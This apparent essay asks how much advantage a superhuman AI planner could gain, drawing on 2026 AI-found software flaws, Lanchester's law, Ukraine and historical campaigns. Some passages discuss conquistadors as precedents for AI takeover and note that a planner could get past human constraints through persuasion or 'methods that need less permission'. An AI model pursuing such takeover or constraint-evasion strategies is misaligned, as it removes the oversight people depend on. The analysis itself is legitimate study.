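Finding flaws in ordinary software no longer requires a frontier laboratory. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year, as KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports. Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, had listed 57,883 in the first eight months, so about 40,000 more were published in the next ten or eleven weeks, at more than twice the earlier rate.

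Some of the growth is only in record-keeping, because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers, but Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to searches with AI. Software makers' repairs are consistent with his view. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in October, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

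VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's flaws, about 0.5%. The many researchers and companies that search code with AI tools found most of the total. No single side has this ability to itself, unlike in the imagined case where only one army has a superhuman planner. When one searcher finds a flaw, another may find it soon afterwards.

The count shows that the world's software contained many times more flaws than its makers had found, including in products that large security teams had examined for decades. It is a poor measure of how much the flaws matter, because a catalogue lists a trivial flaw and a disastrous one as one entry each.

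### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is a harder test of whether experts had missed much. Cryptographers publish their methods, invite everyone to attack them, and come to trust those that survive for years. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves, so any earlier attacker with enough insight could have found them.

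The size of the discovery is still hard for outsiders to judge. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, because publication would help attackers. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. A mathematical weakness can cut the work of breaking a code a thousandfold and still leave far more work than any existing computer could do.

The US government has taken the reported encryption flaws seriously enough to call for a faster switch to newer methods. Three agencies said on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency warned in a separate notice that day of "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.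 Both could be right if the danger is mainly to valuable secrets, which a well-equipped state might store now and read later.

The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, can already replace the old methods. They rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Everyone else who depends on the old methods also has to switch, and an attacker who found the weaknesses independently could use them against anyone who switches late. Two companies made such findings separately, so it would be unwise to assume that nobody else will.

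### Few openings have led to attacks

According to VulnCheck, attackers have so far exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, and that share has stayed the same while the total number of flaws has more than doubled. An earlier analysis, described in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), found that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws discovered by AI.

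If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total grows, the number exploited grows too. Taken at face value, a 1.4% share is about 700 flaws in 2025 and about 1,400 in 2026 up to mid-November. Zero Day Clock warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the total, partly because the rules for issuing identifiers changed and partly because a catalogue may list a flaw long after attacks began. It counted 674 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of about 1,000 a year. The steady percentage is good evidence that most discoveries go unused, but it doesn't show that attackers gained nothing.

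Attackers can also act on a new flaw very quickly. OpenEMR is a free health records system used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it on 8 November and set up decoys in seven countries. The first attacks arrived the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, and some intruders stole database passwords and installed ways to get back in. The attackers came from only 12 internet addresses. More than 100 flaws in OpenEMR became public that month, but the attackers used only 8, apparently because they needed only a few that worked.

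Decoys show that attackers tried to break in, but not how many clinics they reached. A small clinic may not hear about a flaw in its records system for weeks, and attackers may already be exploiting it by then, as Pogorelec (2026) suggests in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*.

Attacks in general also seem to be increasing. On 3 November, British officials had still seen no rise in attacks to match the rise in discoveries. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers had software agents search nonstop for old weaknesses, such as a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They used no new weaknesses. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw. It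 found the agents easy to detect but warned that later versions may be stealthier.

So attackers currently gain more from trying known openings everywhere than from finding clever new ones. Some of what they publish is useless. Peterson, who reviews publicly posted attack code for VulnCheck, reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (2026) that AI-written fakes are now common and that many posts contain no attack code.

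### What slows defenders down

Defenders have the same tools as attackers and some added advantages. They can search their software for flaws before they release it, and they usually have the source code. The companies with the strongest models also give approved defenders fuller access than the public gets. Most of the flaws in the 2026 surge became public because somebody reported them so that they could be fixed.

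Horne says AI is helping people fix flaws faster as well as find them. But much important software depends on a handful of volunteers, and every user still has to install each fix. Attackers were trying the new OpenEMR flaws within a day.

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that AI would favour attackers in the short term because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can try again if an agent makes a mistake, but a hospital's automated defence might cut off the hospital's own patient records. The hospital will therefore want a person to approve each step, which slows the defence to human speed.

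The imbalance may not last, since AI can both find flaws and fix them, and organisations can learn to trust automated defence as it improves. For now, a planner's advantage comes largely from how slowly the other side acts on what it already knows. The Second World War analysts faced the same obstacle when they needed a commander to adopt their results.

### Whether software is typical of conflict

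Most software flaws are mistakes that make a program do something its makers never intended. Repairing a flaw stops attackers from using it and usually doesn't require the defender to give up anything else it values. The maker can then send the repair to every copy of the program. If makers removed flaws faster than they wrote new ones, the slack would shrink, much as it has between the best chess engines. Engineers can also prove mathematically that small, critical programs meet their specifications.

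That end is a long way off for most systems, because programmers keep adding code and organisations keep old machines running. Many intrusions also need no software flaw. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most did so by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Such weaknesses come from how people run organisations, and armies and governments have them too, so this evidence probably applies to other conflicts better than the counts of software flaws do.

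Other weaknesses in war and politics come from scarcity. A country with too few troops for its border has to leave some stretch thinly held, and can reinforce it only by thinning another. A party that moves towards one group of voters may lose another. A planner would find these weaknesses more slowly than it finds software flaws, because it can't test a million attacks on a copy of an army as it can on a copy of a program. But the defender couldn't remove them with a patch.

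## How numbers, production and time limit what planning can achieve

A planner that finds a thinly held stretch of border still needs troops to send through it. A much better chess player can make up for a missing rook, but an army may face an enemy three times its size. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how much better the smaller force would have to be, and military analysts still use his result.

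### Lanchester's square law

Let A and B be the number of units each side has left. Each unit of A destroys enemy units at a rate α, and each unit of B does so at a rate β. These rates combine everything that makes a unit effective, including its weapons, training and tactics. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

> dA/dt = −βB

> dB/dt = −αA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves αA dA = βB dB. Integrating from the start of the battle, when the sides have A₀ and B₀ units, gives

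> α(A₀² − A²) = β(B₀² − B²)

The two sides wipe each other out if αA₀² = βB₀². A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its initial numbers. If 100 units face 300, the sides are evenly matched only when α × 10,000 = β × 90,000, so each unit of the smaller force must be nine times as effective as each unit of the larger. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

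| Effectiveness of each of the 100 units, compared with each of the 300 | Result if both fight to the end |
|---|---|
| Equal | Larger force wins with 283 left |
| 2 times | Larger force wins with 265 left |
| 4 times | Larger force wins with 224 left |
| 9 times | Both sides destroyed |
| 12 times | Smaller force wins with 50 left |

This limits what a planner can achieve by only making each unit more effective. Doubling effectiveness, roughly what the wartime analysts achieved by changing the setting on a depth charge, offsets only 41% more enemy units. An improvement of one hemibel, a factor of about 3.16, offsets 78% more.

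Under the same law, however, a planner can also win by fighting the enemy one part at a time. Suppose the 300 are scattered in ten groups of 30, and the 100 can attack each group separately. Each fight reduces the square of the attackers' numbers by 900, so after ten fights it has fallen from 10,000 to 1,000. The attackers destroy all 300 and have about 32 units left, with no advantage in quality. Lanchester applied this reasoning to Nelson's plan for Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46. In a single line-to-line battle, the British would lose by 1,600 to 2,116. If 32 of their ships attack half the enemy fleet while 8 delay the other half, they come out slightly ahead, by 1,088 to 1,058. The plan works only if the enemy's halves stay apart.

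### How well the law fits real battles

The derivation assumes that every unit can hit any enemy unit and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one. It also assumes that effectiveness never changes, and that nobody retreats or receives reinforcements. If the two sides instead fire blindly into an area, losses also depend on how many targets are in it, and the numbers are no longer squared. The 100 would then need to be only three times as effective.

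The battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 fits the model fairly well. An early study by Engel found reasonable agreement between calculated and actual American casualties, according to The Dupuy Institute, which keeps databases of historical battles. Conditions on Iwo Jima were unusually close to the model because the Japanese garrison could neither leave the island nor receive reinforcements, and nearly all of it fought to the death.

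Lanchester's equations fit larger campaigns badly. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used data from all of Germany's last offensive in the west, including air sorties, and found that neither the square law nor the linear law matched. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted the daily losses well, and that quite different versions fitted about equally badly. The Dupuy Institute compared the ratio of forces with the ratio of losses in 628 engagements and found little consistent relationship.

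These results are stronger evidence against the formula than against the importance of numbers. An outnumbered army tends to fight when it has good ground or prepared defences and to withdraw when it doesn't, so a comparison of battles that took place will understate the advantage of numbers. Even so, the factor of nine comes from the formula and is not a measured fact about war.

### Quantity against quality

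Drones have recently brought the law back to prominence. The Army War College's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* describes a March 2026 article in China's official military newspaper that cites the square law to argue that swarms of cheap, networked drones could win by numbers. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI might affect four contests within war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

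According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, Burdette and colleagues estimate that the Me 262, Germany's jet fighter of 1944–45, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, so by the square law three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to match it. They suspect that nine times is about the largest advantage in quality anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent.

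ScienceBlog illustrates the argument with 300 superb autonomous jets against 950 simpler drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The nine must be the ratio of losses that the two types would start with if they met in equal numbers. ScienceBlog instead describes each jet as killing nine aircraft for every one it loses, but 300 such jets would destroy 2,700 drones. With 900 drones instead of 950 the battle is a draw, so the margin is thinner than ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins "every time" suggests.

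The drones' lower cost makes the case stronger. China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie, so the 950 drones would cost about a third less than the 300 jets. For the same money, a side could buy 4.7 drones per jet, and each jet would have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as effective as a drone to match them.

The supposed ceiling of nine is somewhat doubtful because it comes from one aircraft in one war. In June 1982 Israeli pilots shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon without losing any in air combat, partly because Israel had first jammed the Syrians' communications and destroyed their missile batteries. After that, Syria could no longer fight as a sophisticated peer, even if it had been one before. A superhuman planner would presumably aim for the same kind of result, in which the enemy still has aircraft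 but can't use them effectively.

The 2026 Iran war shows how much an outmatched side can still do with large numbers of missiles and drones. In the 39 days from 28 February to 8 April, the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran and dominated the air. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, hit several American radars, and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. In late June its government remained in place and kept a grip on the Strait of Hormuz. Iran was far from winning on the battlefield, but a better-equipped opponent with well-chosen targets had not been able to stop it from firing.

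### Why a better analyst can still lose to decoys

A planner might avoid a battle decided by numbers by finding the enemy's few important weapons and destroying them first. This requires combining reports from satellites, radars, cameras and intercepted radio into one picture of what is where, which is called information fusion.

Part of the difficulty is computational. Suppose a satellite photographs ten moving vehicles twice. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match the dots in one picture with those in the other. A third picture raises the number to about 13 trillion. A fast algorithm can find the best match between two pictures without trying every possibility. For three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that every known method for solving all cases becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for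 AI* notes that most computer scientists think no method can avoid this.

By itself this is a weak obstacle, since an approximation may be good enough. In the tour of 1.9 million cities, for example, a route close to the shortest is almost as good. But when software matches radar tracks, a nearly optimal match may still locate a missile launcher in the wrong valley. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) add in *Military Deception* that an enemy who knows which shortcuts the software takes can design tricks that exploit them.

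Missing information is the harder limit. Suppose an army has 10 real launchers and 90 decoys that look the same to every available sensor. Any object the analyst picks has a 10% chance of being real, so 20 missiles will hit two launchers on average. Greater intelligence doesn't improve those odds, because nothing in the data distinguishes launchers from decoys. Now suppose a sensor detects a signal that real launchers are three times as likely as decoys to give off. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an object with that signal is real rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. A competent statistician could calculate that figure, and greater intelligence wouldn't change it without more data.

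In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile missile launchers. The US Air Force's own *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) could not confirm any of these claims and concluded that most of the targets were decoys, fuel trucks or other objects that looked like launchers from the air.

A cleverer planner would try to get better data. It might watch which "launchers" receive fuel, or break into the network that gives them orders. Finding such a signal takes ingenuity, so intelligence helps the finder indirectly. It also helps the hider, who already knows the truth about its own forces. Geist and Blumenthal expect automated deception planners, which they call "fog of war machines", to favour the hider overall. They say deception doesn't already dominate warfare because it uses resources that could go into fighting, and is worse than useless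 once the enemy sees through it.

In the RAND report, Burdette and colleagues also think leaders will probably go on setting objectives and letting local units decide how to reach them, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. They don't expect an AI general to direct everything from headquarters, or swarms of drones to decide everything for themselves. They are more hopeful for defenders in cyber conflict, since AI could help programmers reduce flaws in code before it is released. The surge in recorded flaws during 2026 came mostly from code that was already released, so it doesn't yet test that prediction.

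### Biddle's case for force employment

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons, explains the outcomes of battles better than numbers or technology. By about 1914, artillery and machine guns could destroy any mass of troops that moved in the open. By 1918, armies had learned to survive this fire with what Biddle calls the modern system. Small groups move separately from cover to cover while others fire to force the enemy to take cover. Defenders spread out in depth and hold reserves behind the line. These methods undermine Lanchester's assumption that every unit can hit every enemy.

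Biddle chose three battles in which the rival theories predict different results:

| Battle | What material strength would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Michael, March 1918 | Stalemate, since the Germans had few tanks and only a modest overall advantage in numbers | German troops using the modern system broke through and advanced up to 40 miles |
| Operation Goodwood, July 1944 | British breakthrough, with far more tanks and aircraft | A deep German defence stopped the attack after about 7 miles and several hundred tank losses |
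| Desert Storm, 1991 | Coalition victory, but at a substantial cost | Fewer than one coalition soldier in 3,000 died |

Biddle also used a US military combat simulation to refight a Desert Storm tank battle under different conditions. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted sentries, even though the Americans kept all their better equipment. Losses also rose when the Iraqis repeated their mistakes from the actual battle but the Americans lost their technical advantages. Biddle concludes that better technology mainly hurts armies that expose themselves.

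His statistical tests found that population, the size of the armed forces and similar measures predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. But the tests did not measure force employment directly. Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tried to do so in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012) by coding how fully armies had adopted the modern system. Armies that had adopted more of it were more likely to win, even after accounting for material strength. Such coding is hard to keep independent of who won, since historians tend to describe the winner's tactics as good.

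If Biddle is right, better strategy could often have made a very large difference in war. The Iraqi army of 1991, for example, could have done much better with the same tanks. But most of the modern system has been in manuals for a century. Armies fail to use it because it needs junior leaders who can act on their own, and some governments fear officers who can. A superhuman planner could quickly write a perfect training programme, but those leaders would still take years to train.

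### France in 1940

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is probably the best evidence that a change of plan can transform a war even when the forces stay the same. According to Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the Allies had about 4,200 tanks against Germany's 2,400, and about 14,000 artillery pieces against 7,400. Germany had more modern aircraft at the front, but its forces did not make victory in six weeks look likely.

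The original German plan sent the main attack through central Belgium, where the Allies expected it and intended to put their best troops. General Erich von Manstein proposed moving the main attack south, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, to cut those troops off from behind. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying parts of the old plan came down in Belgium, and the following month Hitler adopted a version of Manstein's plan. Seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions went through the Ardennes and met second-rate French units at the river Meuse. The Germans crossed the river on the fourth day of the offensive and reached the Channel a week later.

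The two plans make an unusually clean comparison because the same army could have carried out either within the same few months. Under the first, it would have met the strongest Allied forces head-on. The second was close to a best response to what the Allies were actually doing, since the French commander had sent even his main mobile reserve into the Low Countries.

Manstein's plan was also a gamble. German vehicles jammed the roads for well over 100 miles behind the Meuse, and French aircrews saw some of them. If the Allies had believed the reports and bombed the columns, or kept the reserve near Paris, Manstein might now be remembered for recklessness. Several German generals thought his plan reckless at the time. A superhuman planner on the Allied side would probably have kept the reserve where it could help.

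The victory didn't last, either, and Germany had no plan like Manstein's available to overcome the Allies' later advantage in production. In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 163,000 aircraft, and Germany built about 40,000. Some of the Allied aircraft went to the war against Japan, but if all of them had faced Germany, each German aircraft would have had to be nearly 17 times as effective as an Allied one to match them under the square law.

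### The conquistadors as a precedent

A few people have overcome far worse odds. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had destroyed the Aztec capital by August 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal within about a decade, usually with one or two thousand men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues from these cases that a small group with somewhat better technology and more cunning can sometimes conquer a large region quickly. He stresses that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

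The usual objection is that the Spanish conquests depended on disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, killed the emperor and a large part of the population, and severely disrupted the army's command. An epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war that was only just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo accepts that his thesis needs some disarray of this kind, but thinks it is fairly common. Afonso's victories support Kokotajlo's case, because Asian populations already lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But Afonso took harbours within reach of his ships' guns and never conquered an empire's interior. He also failed at Aden, and lost Goa within months of first capturing it before he took it again.

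Weapons account for some of the rest. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, and they killed thousands without losing a man in the ambush in which they captured the emperor. The definition of strategic slack excludes such advantages in resources.

The Spaniards' local allies matter most for the question of planning. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others who hated Aztec rule besieged the capital alongside fewer than a thousand Spaniards. Counting them, Cortés was not outnumbered hundreds to one, and the result no longer contradicts Lanchester. Numbers still mattered a great deal, but diplomacy shifted them in the Spaniards' favor. Working through interpreters, Cortés found the opportunity for these alliances within months of landing in a country he knew nothing about. This is decent evidence that a capable stranger can sometimes win over an existing army faster than anyone could raise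 a new one.

The Spanish conquests are weaker evidence of how often such attempts work, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Cortés himself lost more than half of his Spaniards in one night in 1520. Kokotajlo reports in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading more history left his overall opinion unchanged, but a proper test would also have to count the failures.

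### What a planner has to wait for

Even a plan that overcomes a disadvantage in numbers takes time to carry out. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks how much extra intelligence adds to output, as economists ask about an extra worker or machine. He lists five things that limit how much it adds, including how long actions take. The table applies all five to a plan that depends on a new missile.

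| Amodei's limit | In a missile programme | What a superhuman planner could change |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Factories need machine tools, and solid fuel needs time to set | Order the work better and start several stages at once |
| Need for data | Nobody knows how the missile behaves until it flies | Choose more informative tests, so that fewer are needed |
| Intrinsic complexity | Turbulent air and an enemy's reactions are hard to predict | Design for a wide margin of error |
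| Constraints from humans | Laws, budgets, safety rules and crews to train | Persuade people, or use methods that need less permission |
| Physical laws | Fuel holds only so much energy | Nothing |

Suppose a programme takes six years, with two for design and four for testing, tooling, production and training. Even if a planner could finish the design instantly, the other four years would remain, so the programme would be only a third shorter.

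The Mustang fighter is an example of how better planning might shorten some of these times more than others. In 1940 its makers had a prototype ready about 100 days after Britain ordered the aircraft, but the Mustang did not see combat until May 1942. It could escort bombers deep into Germany only after engineers gave it a different engine, the Rolls-Royce Merlin. That version first flew in October 1942 and reached combat in December 1943. A better planner could perhaps have proposed the Merlin in 1940 and saved two years, but the fourteen months between first flight and combat would have been much harder to remove.

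Modern programmes are far slower. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that major American weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. Most of the difference from 1940 can't be explained by physics. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI and autonomous drones. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* points out that people have for decades offered creative ideas for fixing defence procurement, but that the political will is missing.

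Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in the long run, though never around physical laws. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* goes further, doubting that anyone can be confident a given bottleneck is unavoidable when AI may put more thought into it than civilisation has put into any subject. That doubt is fair for rules and habits, which people can change overnight in an emergency, but less convincing when the bottleneck is a factory that hasn't been built yet.

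The easiest way to avoid the wait is to choose a plan that needs nothing new. Cheap drones help here. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) observes that they cost orders of magnitude less than today's main weapons and are still good enough for part of the job. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 military aircraft and destroyed about 10, including bombers that Russia no longer makes.

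Few operations have gained as much from so little equipment as Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases, but President Volodymyr Zelensky said it took more than eighteen months to prepare. A superhuman planner might have had the idea sooner and made fewer false starts, but people would still have had to smuggle the drones into Russia and drive them to the bases in trucks.

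## How opponents' countermeasures shrink an advantage

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb worked because Russia did not expect attack drones to launch from trucks parked near its air bases. Within days, Russian police were stopping and searching trucks, and the air force had moved bombers to bases further from Ukraine. The attack did lasting damage, but the method Ukraine had spent so long preparing would now be much harder to use again.

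The American strategist Edward Luttwak sees this pattern throughout war and calls it the "paradoxical logic" of strategy. A company with a good product can usually do better by making more of it. But Luttwak (2002) argued in *Strategy*, a talk about his book of that name, that an army that keeps repeating a winning formula will eventually fail because its victories provoke reactions. Neutral countries start to fear the winner, and beaten enemies find allies. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* quotes the book's general rule that a course of action "cannot persist indefinitely" and tends to turn into its opposite unless something outside the contest changes.

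Reason's *The Paradoxes of War* explains the idea with Luttwak's example of an attacker who can advance along a good road or a bad one. The good road is better until the defender works that out and blocks it. The bad road may then be better, but the attacker loses some fighting power by taking it. In the earlier formulas, the good road is the best response to b₀, the defender's present strategy. Its value falls when the defender changes strategy, as with the switch to paper in rock-paper-scissors.

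Countermeasures also shrink the advantage of new weapons. According to Hood (2020), Luttwak argues in *The Logic of War and Peace* that a new technology gives only a short advantage before opponents find an answer, while less remarkable equipment stays modestly useful for longer. In his extreme case, no countermeasure could defeat an antitank weapon, so armies would stop using tanks and the weapon would have nothing left to destroy.

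Antulio Echevarria, a historian at the US Army War College, thinks the paradoxes disappear on closer inspection. In *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?* (2010), he also disputes the idea that opponents respond readily. He argues that most of America's enemies had used guerrilla methods before the United States displayed its superiority in conventional war in 1991, although many American officials believed this superiority was pushing them towards such methods. Traditions and domestic politics make it hard for armies to change, and America's opponents find it about as hard as America does. Luttwak is probably right that a successful method usually draws a response, but how soon the response comes varies.

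### What a fading advantage is worth

Suppose a new method gives a side an advantage of A per month at first, on whatever scale matters, and that countermeasures halve what is left every h months. After t months the advantage is A × 2^(−t/h) per month. Adding it up over all future months gives

> Total worth = A × h / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The total is proportional to the half-life, so a method that lasts twelve times as long is worth twelve times as much. For a starting advantage of 0.3 a month:

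| Half-life | Worth in the first month | Worth in the first year | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| 24 months | 0.30 | 3.0 | 10.4 |

In a war that lasts a month, the two methods are worth almost the same, because an advantage does not need to last if it ends the conflict before the opponent responds. Germany's 1940 plan left France no time to rebuild its defence. Luttwak describes surprise as a period when the enemy "is not reacting" and the ordinary difficulty of conflict is suspended.

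Few surprises are that decisive. When Britain first used tanks in large numbers, at Cambrai in 1917, they won local successes that the army could not exploit. Isegoria's *Many people in this country believe secret weapons are proper public news* suggests that a secret weapon has a better chance of deciding a war at sea, where there are fewer big battles. In 1592 the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin used armoured "turtle ships" to help win two major battles against Japan, but the war went on until 1598.

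The formula covers only the advantage that an opponent can remove, not what a side gains by correcting its own mistakes. It also covers only one method, and a planner could keep finding new ones. At a half-life of two months, each method in the table is worth about 0.87, so a staff that finds one every six months would sustain an average advantage of 0.14 a month, and a planner that finds one every month would sustain 0.87. This assumes that the effects add up and that countering one method doesn't also weaken the next. If both assumptions hold, a superhuman planner could gain as much from finding methods quickly as from finding very good ones.

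### How long new methods have lasted in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced some rough measurements of h. One of the fastest declines was in the accuracy of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Patt (2024), of the Hudson Institute think tank, told a House of Representatives subcommittee that 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jamming (quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system*, 2024). That is a half-life of about 12 days. At that rate, a starting advantage of 0.3 a month is worth less than 0.2 in total. Patt added that a new weapon system is at its peak for only about two weeks.

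Ukraine's own assessments show a slower decline. According to a Washington Post report in the Sun Journal, based on confidential Ukrainian documents, the hit rate fell below 10% over months, and Ukraine then stopped using the shells. If a fall from 70% to 10% took six months, for example, the half-life was about two months. In both accounts, jamming removed most of the shell's value, but the half-life remains uncertain by a factor of several.

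Broader estimates also range from weeks to months. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) reports that new battlefield technology stayed in service for about seven months in 2022, three to four months in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. The article gives no source for these figures. They also measure how soon an army replaced its equipment, which it may do because it has found something better, even if the old equipment still works. According to the think tank CEPA, Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, put the cycle of new drones and defences at two weeks to three months.

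The advantage from a new tactic can fade just as quickly. In the autumn of 2025, Russian armoured vehicles began to attack under thick fog, which hid them from Ukrainian drones. CEPA reports that this worked for a few weeks before Ukraine adapted. In those weeks, however, Russian troops broke through the lines around the city of Pokrovsk, which hastened the collapse of its defences, and Ukraine's adaptation did not restore them.

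The most detailed record concerns the Geran, Russia's version of an Iranian attack drone that finds its way by satellite signals. Ukraine jams those signals, and Russia responds with antennas made of several elements that together cancel out interference. An antenna with n elements can resist n − 1 sources of jamming. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, from another think tank, traces the contest through wreckage and official reports:

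- Ukraine intercepted 77% of Gerans in February 2024 and 97% in May, so the share that got through fell from 23% to 3%.
- A Russian technical report blamed a new antenna for the losses, because its makers had apparently put two four-element units side by side, and recommended a circle of eight elements instead.
- Gerans carried a circular antenna by January 2025, a 16-element version by March and a different 16-element layout by about June.

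The fall from 23% to 3% corresponds to a half-life of about a month, and the repair took about eight months. CSIS isn't sure that Gerans carried the faulty antenna in early 2024, so something else may explain part of the fall. In early 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force official said that, even with the later antennas, jamming and false signals could still stop nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks.

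Adaptation also takes longer than the fastest examples suggest. In November 2023 a Geran flew with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail, probably to report its position and reveal where Ukraine had air defences. By June 2025, nineteen months later, nearly all Gerans carried a standard version. Other experiments, such as a Starlink terminal, were not adopted.

Yet the Geran has stayed useful for four years while its antennas, radios and warheads kept changing. Russia has upgraded older weapons in a similar way. The US Defense Intelligence Agency confirmed that ballistic missiles with improved manoeuvring had made Ukraine's American-made Patriot defences less effective, according to TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. The ability to keep producing new tricks is worth much more than any single trick, which may lose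 half its effect within weeks, and that ability depends on factories as well as ideas. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told The Strategist that innovation was "not the decisive factor" and that the real competition was in producing more.

### Radar against the U-boats

The U-boat war shows how much a side can gain even from an advantage that its opponent eventually removes. U-boats travelled on the surface at night to recharge their batteries, and Allied aircraft used radar to find them. Each side then answered the other:

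| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | British aircraft begin night attacks with radar and a powerful searchlight |
| From about August 1942 | U-boats receive Metox, a receiver that detects the radar and gives them time to dive |
| March 1943 | Aircraft begin to use radar with a 10-centimetre wavelength, which Metox cannot detect |
| Autumn 1943 | U-boats receive Naxos, a receiver for the new wavelength |

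The first method worked well for only two or three months. The third was in use for more than half a year before U-boats received a countermeasure, Naxos. In May 1943 Germany lost about 40 U-boats and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes. The new radar was only one cause of these losses, along with larger convoys, escort carriers and codebreaking. Naxos could not replace the trained crews already lost.

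Germany could have countered 10-centimetre radar sooner. In February 1943 its engineers recovered a set from a British bomber shot down near Rotterdam, months before U-boats had a receiver that could detect it. The navy nevertheless spent part of that summer suspecting that aircraft were homing in on faint signals from the U-boats' own Metox receivers, and told crews to switch them off.

The Germans introduced torpedoes that steered towards the noise of a ship and often aimed them at the escorts. As StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2004) explains, even a miss could help the Germans, because it forced the escort out of position and let a U-boat attack the merchant ships. Escorts then towed decoys to draw the torpedoes away. The decoys made them safer but less able to hear what was around them, so the torpedo kept some value even when it missed.

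### Beating a superhuman Go program

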